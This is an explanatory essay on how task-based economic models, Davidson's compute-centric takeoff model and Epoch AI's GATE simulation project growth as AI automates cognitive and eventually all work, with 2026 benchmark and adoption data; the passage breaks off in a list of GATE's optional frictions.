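# Economic growth after AI automates most cognitive work, and what task-based models can say about it

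## How task-based models turn automation into growth

Task-based models describe an economy as a long list of tasks, such as drafting a contract or laying a brick, each of which a person or a machine can do. Under automation, machines take over tasks from people, and output grows because the number of machines can increase faster than the number of people. Economists built the first of these models with industrial machinery in mind. More recently, they and AI researchers have applied them to AI, often to work out how fast output would rise while AI is taking over more tasks. A separate question is how fast the economy would grow once AI can do most cognitive work, and whether the usual models can help answer that.

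The baseline for comparison is steady US growth of roughly 2 percent a year over 150 years, which doubles output about every 35 years, according to the economist Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Jones thinks automated intelligence could well speed up growth, but expects slow-moving tasks to limit the acceleration.

Cognitive automation means that AI can do nearly all the work that a person could do remotely at a computer. Full automation means that machines can do every task on the list, including physical tasks such as bricklaying, so it requires capable robots as well as capable software. Half of the tasks by number may make up much more or less than half by value. A task's value weight is the fraction of total cost or output that it accounts for in a stated year. The year matters because a task soon accounts for a smaller fraction once machines do it cheaply.

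### Origins

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the first task-based model to the economist David Champernowne in 1961. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, applied such a model to a growing economy, where inventions save labour but require more capital. In the model, firms install a machine only if wages are high enough to make it profitable. Each machine leaves more capital for each remaining worker, which raises wages and makes the next machine worth installing.

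Growth rates and capital's share of income both stayed fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, as Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, although the theory implies that both should have risen as automation went on. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) adds the invention of new tasks for people to the theory. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages the creation of new tasks, so the two can stay in balance. Some later economic models of AI return to a fixed list of tasks and add an account of how growing computing power lets machines take over the tasks on it.

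### The task function

One of those models is *GATE* (2025), which the research group Epoch AI built to simulate AI and the world economy. It contains the standard task function:

T = ( ∫₀¹ T_i^ρ di )^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

T_i is the total amount of task i that people and machines do, and T is the economy's total effective labour. The tasks lie along a line from 0 to 1, so a stretch of length 0.5 holds half of them. The formula raises each amount to the power ρ, averages the results along the line, and then raises that average to the power 1/ρ. If all the amounts are equal, T equals that common amount. Otherwise, ρ determines how much a large amount of one task makes up for a small amount of another.

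The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, a more intuitive measure of the same thing. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by σ percent. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, illustrate a σ of zero with left and right shoes, which people buy in pairs whatever the prices. A good that becomes plentiful takes up a smaller share of spending when σ is below 1, as food did, but a larger share when σ is above 1, as factory goods did when they could replace handmade ones.

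When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and every task is essential, so T falls to zero if any task is left undone. A large amount raised to a negative power is close to zero, so an abundant task adds almost nothing to the average, while a small amount raised to the same power is large and dominates it. Suppose an economy is half office work and half manual work, and ρ is an illustrative −0.65, which makes σ about 0.61. Doubling the office work raises T by 36 percent. Multiplying the office work by a thousand raises T to 2.86 times its original level, and even an infinite amount would raise it to only 2.9 times.

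Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links: essential tasks that hold back total output, however much of everything else there is. In their simplest example, an economy has infinite amounts of every task except one, and its output equals the amount of that one. (The example needs a countable list. On a continuous line a single task has no width, and the essential thing is any slice of the line, however thin.)

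If every task is essential, nobody would want to add a new one, because it could also hold output back. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reach this conclusion for negative ρ in the revised *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Nakamura and Zeira set σ above 1 because firms in their model would otherwise never adopt new tasks. Jones and Tonetti keep σ below 1 and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. In their example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

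A σ below 1 is the more cautious assumption for studying very advanced AI. With σ above 1, an unlimited supply of any subset of tasks would be enough for unlimited output, leaving little to analyse. The evidence also seems to favour a σ below 1, though economists disagree considerably about how far below.

### What unlimited machine labour adds

Suppose that machines can do a fraction f of the tasks, and can do as much of them as anyone wants. Before automation each task had one unit of human labour, so T was 1. Each automated task now contributes infinity raised to a negative power, which is zero. What remains in the average is a stretch of length 1 − f with one unit of human labour per task, and so

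T = (1 − f)^(1/ρ)

if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) units of labour, and T is larger by that same factor. With ρ at −0.65 the results are as follows.

| Share of tasks automated | Gain in T if displaced workers stay idle | Gain in T if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times |
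| 99% | 1,190 times | 119,000 times |
| 100% | no finite answer | no finite answer |

Trammell and Korinek derive the version with movement in a different way. In their reading, automation with negative ρ works like an improvement in labour rather than in machines, as though each worker had become 345 times as productive. Automation concentrates workers on the few tasks that still limit output and spreads machines more thinly over more tasks.

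The gap between the two columns is a large uncertainty. GATE offers both cases as settings, with free movement as the default. According to its documentation, neither is realistic, because retraining and job search take time. The free-movement figure becomes harder to believe as f rises. At 99 percent, it assumes that the whole workforce moves into the last 1 percent of tasks and does them as well as the people who did them before. If those tasks are surgery or judging court cases, workers won't be able to retrain for them quickly.

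The value of σ matters about as much. Lowering it from 0.61 to 0.2 shrinks the gains at 90 percent automation to 1.8 times if workers don't move to other work and 18 times if they do. As σ approaches zero, the gain without movement disappears, and automation helps only by freeing people for other work.

Real tasks differ in importance, but both formulas still hold if f measures value weight in the year before automation. The difference between cognitive and full automation starts to matter here. The forum post *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses an estimate by researcher Matthew Barnett, who used the language model GPT-4o to sort tasks by whether a person could do them remotely. About 34 percent could be done remotely. Barnett then asked how much output would rise if the remote workforce grew a thousandfold. Output rises about 300-fold with an optimistic σ of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with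 a pessimistic σ of 0.5.

This wide range comes mainly from the choice of σ. With a share of 34 percent and σ at 10, the task function does give a gain of about 300. With σ at 0.5, the gain is 1.5 without movement and 2.3 with it, and even infinitely many remote workers would barely change that. At the −0.65 used in the table, the two gains are 1.9 and 2.9. So if cognitive automation covers only a third of the task list by value, its gains would be smaller than those in the table's first row. I would be wary of the 34 percent, which rests on a language model's sorting and may understate the value of remote work if that work pays better than average. But the true share would have to be much higher for cognitive automation alone to produce the gains in the lower rows.

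T is only one input to output, which in GATE also depends on physical capital and, optionally, on something in fixed supply such as land. Suppose effective labour has a weight of two thirds, roughly its historical share of income, and capital has the rest. A 35-fold gain in T then multiplies output by about 11 if the capital stock stays the same. Output eventually rises by the full factor of 35 if investors build up capital in proportion to it, but this takes years of construction.

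### From one-off gains to a growth rate

Each row of the table shows a jump from one level to another, so the growth rate it implies depends on how long the jump takes. A 35-fold gain means growth of 19 percent a year if it takes twenty years and 7 percent a year if it takes fifty. The 345-fold gain under free movement, spread over twenty years, means growth of 34 percent a year. That would count as explosive growth, defined as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years.

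The forum post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that AI could bring unprecedented growth while still falling well short of doing every task. On these numbers that is right, but only while the automated share keeps rising. An economy that automates 90 percent of tasks and gets stuck there has its 35-fold gain and then slows to whatever pace the remaining tasks allow.

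Automation can also sustain steady growth for a very long time. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The remainder shrinks but never reaches zero, and output per person grows at a constant rate if people save enough for the capital stock to keep up. With ρ at −0.65, each 1 percent of the remaining tasks automated in a year adds about 2.5 percentage points of growth. Matching the historical US growth rate of 2 percent a year would require automating only 0.8 percent of the remaining tasks annually. Trammell and Korinek note that the last few centuries could be interpreted this way, with AI continuing an old trend.

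The result is again sensitive to σ. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, uses an automation rate of about 2 percent a year and a σ of 0.2. If that means 2 percent of the remaining tasks, the simple formula gives growth of 2.5 percent a year. With a σ of 0.61, the same automation rate gives 5.1 percent.

### When machines can do every task

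The table has no finite answer at 100 percent because it assumes unlimited machine labour. Below 100 percent, that assumption is a harmless simplification, because human labour limits output long before machine labour does. One way to measure its effect is to assume that each automated task has a finite number of machine workers for every person who used to do it, and that the displaced workers stay idle.

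| Machine workers per former human worker | Gain in T at 90% automated | Value weight of the automated tasks by then | Gain in T at 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 times | 31% | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 30 times | 9% | 1,000 times |
| 10,000 | 33 times | 2% | 10,000 times |

With 90 percent of tasks automated, a hundred times as many machines raises T from 19 to 33, and the ceiling is 35, so a forecaster could get output about right without knowing much about the number of machines. With 100 percent automated, a hundred times as many machines means a hundred times as much effective labour, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the number of machines. The task function was built to describe how people limit output, which they no longer do at full automation, and nothing in it determines how many machines there will be.

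(The third column explains why a value weight needs a date. Nine tenths of the old list ends up as 2 percent of spending, because the machines have made those tasks so cheap.)

People may keep working even after every task can be automated. In Trammell and Korinek's version, there are at first too few machines to do every task, so people still do some of them. But a worker then earns only what a machine would earn doing the same work, and extra workers affect output only as extra machines would.

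What takes over from the task function is an account of how machines accumulate. An accumulable input is one that people can increase by investing output in it, such as machines, chips or robots. Human labour has never been one, since no factory can turn this year's profits into more adults next year. AI changes that, and in GATE growth gradually converges on the pattern economists call AK growth, after the equation Y = AK. Output Y is proportional to the stock of machines K, and A is the output that one unit of machinery yields in a year. If owners reinvest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the growth rate is

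g = sA − δ

With illustrative values of 0.4 for A and 5 percent for δ, machinery worth $100 produces $40 of output in a year, and $5 of the machinery wears out. If the owners reinvest 20 percent of output, they add $8 of machines and lose $5, so the stock and output both grow by 3 percent. If they reinvest 60 percent, they add $24 and growth is 19 percent. Reinvesting less than 12.5 percent would not replace all the machines that wear out.

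Neither f nor σ appears in this formula. Bayesian Investor likewise argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The disputes that produced such different numbers in the first table therefore don't matter for growth after full automation, which depends on two other quantities.

One is the reinvestment rate s. In the example, the whole difference between 3 and 19 percent comes from how much people choose to consume. Trammell and Korinek review models in which AI itself can raise or lower saving. A high return on machines gives people a reason to save more. But if workers do most of the saving and automation lowers their wages, total saving can fall and reduce output.

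The other is A, and the results here depend heavily on its illustrative value of 0.4. With a δ of 5 percent and all output reinvested, growth is 35 percent a year, so this economy can cross the explosive threshold only if its people consume less than an eighth of what it produces. At a reinvestment rate of 20 percent, A would have to be above 1.75, meaning that machines would have to produce output equal to their own value in less than seven months. Whether robots and chip factories could ever do so is an engineering question that a task list does not help answer.

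A need not stay constant either. Total factor productivity is the part of output that labour, capital and other inputs do not account for, and it rises when people find better designs and methods. GATE holds it fixed, so all growth in that model comes from accumulation and from better and cheaper computing. If total factor productivity rises steadily in a fully automated economy, A rises with it and the growth rate keeps climbing, even more so if machines also do the research. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion. They use Type II for the mathematical case of infinite output in finite time, which they consider physically impossible.

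Task-based models can also include an input that nobody can make more of, such as land. If machine-made goods can readily replace land, AK growth continues much as before. If they cannot, so that the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is below 1, output approaches a fixed ceiling however many machines are built, and nearly all income goes to landowners.

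## Davidson's takeoff model: from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks

The growth formulas for full automation apply only once machines can do every task. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson estimated how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. He wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson calls this interval takeoff. In the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI development and the world economy, it lasts about three years. Epoch AI programmed the simulation and later built GATE from similar parts.

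### The milestone

In Davidson's model, a cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that their brain does on site. For a plumber, that includes looking at the leak, choosing a repair and deciding on each hand movement. AI can readily *perform* a task if adapting workflows to use it would be profitable, and organisations could do so within a year if they made it a priority. AI can readily *automate* the task if there is also enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can readily perform practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

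The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the share of total wages that people earn while doing it. World wages were about $50 trillion a year, so a weight of 1 percent represented about $500 billion in annual wages. The report uses weights for 2020, while Davidson's summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses weights for 2022. The choice of year makes little difference because AI did so little paid work in either one.

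Davidson admits that the 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI could pass a 5 percent threshold by automating a single activity such as driving, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy. Labour receives about half of the world's $100 trillion output, so a fifth of its tasks are worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

The 100 percent endpoint covers more than the remote computer work that cognitive automation usually refers to. The model has no physical labour, because it assigns a fixed set of tasks to physical capital and the rest to people, and counts everything people do as cognitive. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* describes a better model, in which robots take over physical labour through a separate process. Without that process, AI that automates all cognitive tasks in the simulation has replaced all human work, although in reality people would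 still be needed for physical labour. Barnett's estimate put remote work at only 34 percent of tasks.

### Crossing a 10,000-fold gap

The model ties what AI can do to the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of training methods. If it doubles, developers get the same result from half the computation. Davidson assumes that AGI could have been trained with the methods of 2020, given enough computation. The central guess is 10³⁶ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, which is roughly 300 billion times the 3 × 10²⁴ or so used in the largest training run at the time.

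AI that could do 20 percent of tasks would need 10³² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the requirement for AGI. Nobody can measure this gap directly, so the estimate relies on weak evidence. In people, a brain 10 percent larger is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating that relationship far beyond the human range suggests a gap of about 100-fold. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as its predecessor GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more steps of that size might close the gap, which would make it nearly 100,000-fold. Anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold seems plausible on this evidence.

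Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* shows why the brain comparison is hard to trust. If people of low intelligence can do 20 percent of jobs, differences in human brain size imply a gap of less than 10-fold. But AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays that such people could not. Machines with such uneven abilities might automate 20 percent of tasks long before they could do the rest, which would make the gap wide.

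The model interpolates between the two milestones. The size of the gap between them determines the whole curve, and each tenfold increase in effective compute unlocks more tasks than the one before. Going from 1 to 20 percent of tasks always takes half as many tenfold increases as going from 20 to 100 percent. With the central values, 1 percent of tasks requires 10³⁰ FLOP, 20 percent requires 10³² and 100 percent requires 10³⁶. The *Takeoff speeds report* says the stretch from 1 to 20 percent is probably longer than the model assumes. But in scenarios where AGI is easier to train, a longer stretch would have implied that existing AI could already do well over 1 percent of tasks, and AI revenue at the time was far too low for that.

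Automation also requires running enough copies of the AI to do the work. This rarely limits automation in the simulation, because with the central parameter values, the world's chips could run about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time developers could train it. Developers could use some of the spare computing power to let weaker systems think for longer, which Davidson thinks might reduce the training requirement for full automation 10- to 1,000-fold.

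Spending and research increase effective compute. In the model, investors "wake up" to AI's value once it can automate about 6 percent of tasks. World spending on chips then doubles about every three years, and developers devote a growing fraction of those chips to the largest training run. Each doubling of cumulative research effort produces about five doublings of computation per dollar and about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. As AI takes over tasks in production and in chip and software research, it increases the money available and speeds up the research that improves it.

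Davidson models the gains from partial automation using the standard task function with ρ at −0.5, which makes σ about 0.67. Leaving physical capital aside, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by two to eight if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, depending on how much AI labour is available.

The estimate of takeoff changed a good deal as the calculation became more elaborate:

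| Version of the calculation | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate from rising human investment alone | 8 |
| Simulation with further bottlenecks, still without help from AI | 12 |
| Simulation with AI automating research and production | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The drop from twelve years to five comes entirely from AI speeding up both its own development and the growth of the economy that funds it. The last drop occurs because the gap is smaller than 10,000-fold in many of the 10,000 simulations, and because AI research is easier to automate than other work in some of them.

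### A forecast from 2023

The Davidson report repeats the 10,000 simulations with a much lower training requirement for AGI. The takeoff lengths in this table exclude runs in which AI fails to reach 100 percent of cognitive tasks by 2100, so they omit some of the slowest cases.

| Result | Median requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Median year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2033 |
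| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

A short technical account, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives slightly different medians of 3.6 years for takeoff and 2045 for full cognitive automation. This difference is tiny compared with the effect of changing the inputs. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, takeoff with the central training requirement lasts about five months if the other inputs are all aggressive and 27 years if they are all conservative. The two inputs that matter most are the training requirement and the size of the gap, and both are guesses. The range of results therefore reflects one careful forecaster's uncertainty in 2023, when there was little data to narrow it.

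Davidson also treated the median with caution. The summary post gives a 25 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and a 20 percent chance of one longer than ten years. These personal estimates account for sudden jumps in ability, which cannot happen in the model, and for practical delays, which it omits.

### What a value weight hides

How fast value weights drift depends on σ. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a group of tasks makes up a third of output. Machines then raise the quantity of these tasks a hundredfold, while the quantity of everything else stays the same. Buyers will take a hundred times as much only if the relative price of these tasks falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was. Spending on them, relative to spending on the rest, therefore falls to a hundredth of what it was, from 1/2 to 1/200. Their share of output falls from 33 percent to about 0.5 percent, while total output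 rises by 49 percent.

With Davidson's σ of 0.67, the share falls only to about 5 percent and output doubles. In a reply to readers' questions, Davidson gives the example that if AI multiplied the number of therapists by 100, the real value of the therapy industry would rise by much less than 100-fold, because the price of therapy would fall.

"A third of tasks by 2020 value" and "a third of today's value" therefore refer to different amounts of automation. In the example with σ at 0.5, AI now does a third of the 2020 list, and the other two thirds account for nearly all spending. If AI next automates tasks worth a third of *current* value, it adds only 22 percent of the 2020 list, for a total of 56 percent, whereas another third of the 2020 list would bring the total to 67 percent. After one more step the totals are 70 and 100 percent. With fixed weights, AI finishes the list in three steps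 of a third each, but if the weights are updated after every step, it can keep automating another third of the economy without ever finishing.

Similar automation has happened before, but over a much longer time. According to the summary post, machines may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, weighted by their importance in the economy at that time, when most people worked in agriculture. The remaining tasks have since grown to fill most people's working lives.

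The same drift makes revenue a poor measure of automation. Davidson noted that AI earned $10 billion to $100 billion a year and inferred that it could readily automate less than 1 percent of tasks. That inference was reasonable while AI did little and its services were still fairly scarce. It would be badly wrong in the example above, where machines do a third of the tasks on the 2020 list but account for half a percent of the spending.

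Fixed weights have their own weakness, which is that the task list goes out of date as new kinds of work appear that nobody paid for in 2020. AI that can do every task on the 2020 list may be unable to do the new ones. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests treating a new task as a new use of an old one, whose weight then rises if people still do it. But Davidson concedes that a fixed list is misleading and that the objection makes the percentage less meaningful. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, already gives some reason to take the objection seriously. It found clients asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways.

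### Ability, use and output in 2026

AI that could automate 20 percent of tasks might still do very few of them, and output might have grown by less than expected from the work it does. Researchers measure AI's ability, its use and output in different ways, and none of these measures gives Davidson's percentage directly.

The best-known test of AI's ability to do paid remote work is the Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, data analysis and video animation, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

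The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best automation rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the July record, according to the news site The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that it also gave the new models stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a project. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that this included a second AI agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects before US export controls cut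 the test short, and its rate would have been 14.6 percent if it had failed the other 22.

Each attempt could cost up to $150, and about five out of six failed. A client who had to pay for the failures as well could therefore spend up to about $930 for each acceptable result, while the projects were worth $600 each on average ($144,000 in total). AI would save money on average only if clients could tell in advance which projects it could do, or if each attempt cost well under the $150 limit.

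Sixteen percent of these projects differs from 16 percent of cognitive tasks by 2020 value. The index counts each project once, whatever its price, and covers only work that people buy from freelancers. It understates the share of tasks AI can do, because AI that does nine tenths of every project but gets the last tenth wrong would score zero. It also overstates the share of jobs AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean AI could automate whole digital professions. They say the same of GDPval and APEX-Agents, two other tests of professional work. The index is more useful for showing the trend in AI's abilities. The best rate rose more than sixfold in nine months.

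AI use is easier to count, but the counts provide little information about tasks. A firm that drafts one newsletter with AI and a firm that runs its accounts with it would both count as users. According to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of US businesses and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

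In the summary post, Davidson expects the share of tasks AI can do to rise from 20 to 100 percent in about three years, but the share it actually does to take about ten years to rise from 20 to more than 95 percent. New technologies have usually taken decades to affect growth noticeably. Workers and organisations that AI threatens to replace will try to block it, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to AI that seems safe.

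There is even less evidence on output. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Profit is only a rough proxy for output, since competition can lead firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. How much of the gain appears in GDP then depends on price indexes. Davidson's $10 trillion figure for the 20 percent milestone assumes that firms have adopted AI wherever it would be profitable, and surveys of AI use suggest that they are far from doing so.

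### After the last task

Most of the limitations Davidson lists concern the period before AGI. The model omits delays between developing and deploying AI, shortages of training data, and firms' weighing of profits before they invest. It also assumes that workers whose tasks are automated move to other tasks at once, so there is no unemployment until AI automates 100 percent of tasks. Davidson calls this lack of unemployment unrealistic. AI's abilities improve smoothly in the model, whereas the *Takeoff speeds report* puts the probability of a large, sudden jump around the human level at about 6 percent.

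The *Takeoff speeds report* mostly covers the transition to AGI, with much less on its aftermath. It defends this choice with a small model in which AGIs only improve their own software. Once they have doubled their total cognitive output, they can do the same amount of research in half the time. But further improvements are usually harder to find, so the next doubling takes more than half as long as the last. Progress can accelerate from one doubling to the next, but only gradually. A sudden acceleration is more likely to come from the arrival of AGI itself, for example if output took a year to double just before it and a week just after. This argument concerns how abruptly AI research speeds up and doesn't include a growth rate for the economy.

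The report gives growth rates for a fully automated economy, but they depend heavily on how well cognitive work can replace physical capital. An early version of the model sets σ between the two at 1, which keeps each one's share of output at a half. If effective compute then grows by 100 percent a year, AI adds 30 percentage points to growth when it has automated 60 percent of cognitive tasks, and 50 points when it has automated all of them. Those rates would count as explosive growth, and they would last as long as compute kept growing that fast.

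The final version sets σ below 1, so physical capital limits output. With unlimited AGIs but no more buildings and machines than before, output would rise about sixfold according to Davidson's summary, or about fourfold according to a footnote to the full report. The task function gives the fourfold figure when unlimited labour does half the tasks by value and ρ is −0.5.

An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* follows the simulated economy further. Output levels off after the jump, so reinvestment levels off too, and physical capital grows at a roughly constant pace. Growth eventually picks up because total factor productivity keeps rising at a preset rate, but physical capital takes many decades to start doubling every year. Davidson calls this delay unrealistically long. He expects billions of AGIs to need far less time to design robot factories that could collectively reproduce themselves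 within a year. The simulation cannot produce such factories because its AIs research only chips and software.

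## What Epoch AI's GATE model says before and after full automation

Davidson's simulation sets AI investment by a fixed rule, under which spending takes off once AI can do about 6 percent of tasks, whether or not the investment would be profitable. In GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, an imaginary planner instead divides the world's output each year between consumption and several kinds of investment, choosing the division that gives people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. GATE therefore gives a fuller account of how an economy might reach full automation. It can also simulate growth after that point, but those growth rates depend on simplifications that Epoch AI made to study the period before full automation.

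### From investment to AI workers

The planner can invest output in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, in chips, or in research on hardware and software. Better hardware raises the number of calculations per dollar spent on new chips, while better software makes every chip more productive, including those already in data centres. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, knew of no earlier economic model that made this distinction and thought it critical for studying investment.

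Chips lose 30 percent of their capacity a year through failure and obsolescence. Buying many at once is expensive because chip factories take about two years to build. In *GATE*, the cost of each new chip therefore rises steeply with how fast the planner adds them. On the default settings, replacing the lost capacity costs 2.3 times what it would without this increase. Expanding the stock by 30 percent a year raises the multiple to 4.7, and doubling the stock in a year raises it to 16.

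In GATE, computation per dollar can rise at most 100,000-fold from its 2025 level, and software efficiency at most 10,000-fold. Waste heat also limits the world's chips to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. Epoch AI derived this limit by assuming that computing could use 1 percent of the energy the Earth receives from the sun.

The planner then splits effective compute between training AI and running it. Training a model uses compute once, because developers can copy the trained model as often as they like, while running it uses compute every time. Running an AI for longer on a task can also let it do tasks that its training alone would not allow. By default, a hundredfold increase in computation per task makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training. This works up to a 100,000-fold increase, which makes up for a shortfall of about 300-fold.

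Training compute, adjusted for longer thinking, determines the automated share f. AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and the share stays there until adjusted training compute C reaches roughly 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. Between that point and 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, the share follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.5) / 6

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can automate, so the share is 55 percent at 10³³·⁵ FLOP. In Davidson's curve, later increases add more than earlier ones.

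The number of AI workers on a task is the compute that the planner devotes to it, divided by the compute needed to match one person for a year. That requirement rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP for the easiest task, which Epoch AI modelled on recognising printed characters, to 10²⁴ for the hardest, which it based on an estimate of the computation in a human brain. At the start, the world has 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI. That is enough for 10 trillion AI workers on the easiest task, about 300 million on a task halfway along the list, or 10,000 on the hardest. (In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the real compute buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.)

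People and AI workers together supply effective labour T, through the standard task function. Output is then

Y = T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

where K is ordinary capital and F is something in fixed supply, such as land. (The full version also multiplies by total factor productivity, which stays constant.) The default weights are 0.35 for α and 0 for μ, which leaves 0.65 for labour. Doubling effective labour alone raises output by 57 percent, while doubling capital as well doubles it. The planner then has more output to divide, and the cycle starts again.

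In the default run, the planner knows from the beginning how much compute every task will require. No formula gives the best plan, so the software starts with a guess covering 160 years and improves it step by step.

### The evidence for the defaults

Users can change most of the settings on a website, within limits. The ones that matter most here are as follows.

| Setting | Default | Permitted range | Basis |
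|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ | A 2020 estimate based on brains and evolution, which Epoch AI calls "highly uncertain" |
| Part of the remaining distance to that requirement over which automation happens | 55% | 40% to 80% | "Weak evidence", in Epoch AI's words |
| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Middle of a published range of elasticities |
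| Weight of capital, α | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Historical income shares |
| Weight of a fixed input, μ | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | A choice to leave land and resources out |
| Steepness of the cost of adding chips | 4 | 3 to 5 | An assumption that chips are harder to scale than other capital, which has a 2 |

According to Epoch AI's documentation, the results depend most on the two settings at the top of the table and on how much research improves hardware and software. These include the two settings with the least evidence. Only α has a long statistical record.

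GATE's training requirement comes from a report by Ajeya Cotra. Davidson's figure of 10³⁶ FLOP has a similar origin. But it assumes 2020 software, while GATE counts software progress only from 2025. At GATE's assumed pace, five years of progress would have cut the requirement more than tenfold. Full automation is therefore about 40 times as demanding in GATE as in Davidson's model, although the two headline figures look almost the same.

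*GATE* takes its value of ρ from a 2019 survey by Knoblach and colleagues, which put the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at between 0.45 and 0.87. The survey is weak support for that value because ρ describes substitution between one labour task and another. Even if the two elasticities were equal, the range would be too wide to show how much automation raises effective labour. With 90 percent of tasks automated, unlimited machine labour and no movement of workers, effective labour rises 6.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.45 and nearly five-million-fold at 0.87.

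The paper explains that Epoch AI chose a starting share of 10 percent because it makes the model match past spending on computing. Epoch AI also found support for it in an estimate of how much automation changed the tasks in production between 1987 and 2017. The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) complained in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, that the share seemed to come from nowhere. Their complaint still has some force, because neither the spending data nor the estimate measures what AI could do in 2025.

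Benzell and Fradkin's more serious objection was that the shape of the map from compute to automated tasks was made up. When Fradkin narrowed the range over which automation happens from 55 to 40 percent, the surge in growth came in 2028 instead of 2027. Fradkin said the number's influence on the results was suspicious because nobody knows what it should be.

### Growth on the way to full automation

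When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent a year while automation is under way, or about 6 to 60 percent. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in the default run, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when about 50 to 70 percent of tasks are automated. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, had expected explosive growth but were surprised that it came so early.

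The task function shows where this growth comes from. If machine labour is unlimited, displaced workers move freely to other tasks, and the capital stock stays the same, raising the automated share of tasks from 30 to 40 percent increases output by 29 percent, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent more than triples output. When 30 percent of tasks are automated, growth of 20 percent a year therefore requires the share to rise by about seven percentage points a year. Under GATE's mapping from training compute to automation, training compute must triple each year to achieve that.

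So the growth rate at any given share of automated tasks depends on how fast the economy is automating the remaining tasks, and this source of growth disappears at full automation.

Epoch AI added three optional frictions to make the simulation less extreme:

- Developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they do less of it.
- Investors are unsure how much AI will ever be able to automate.
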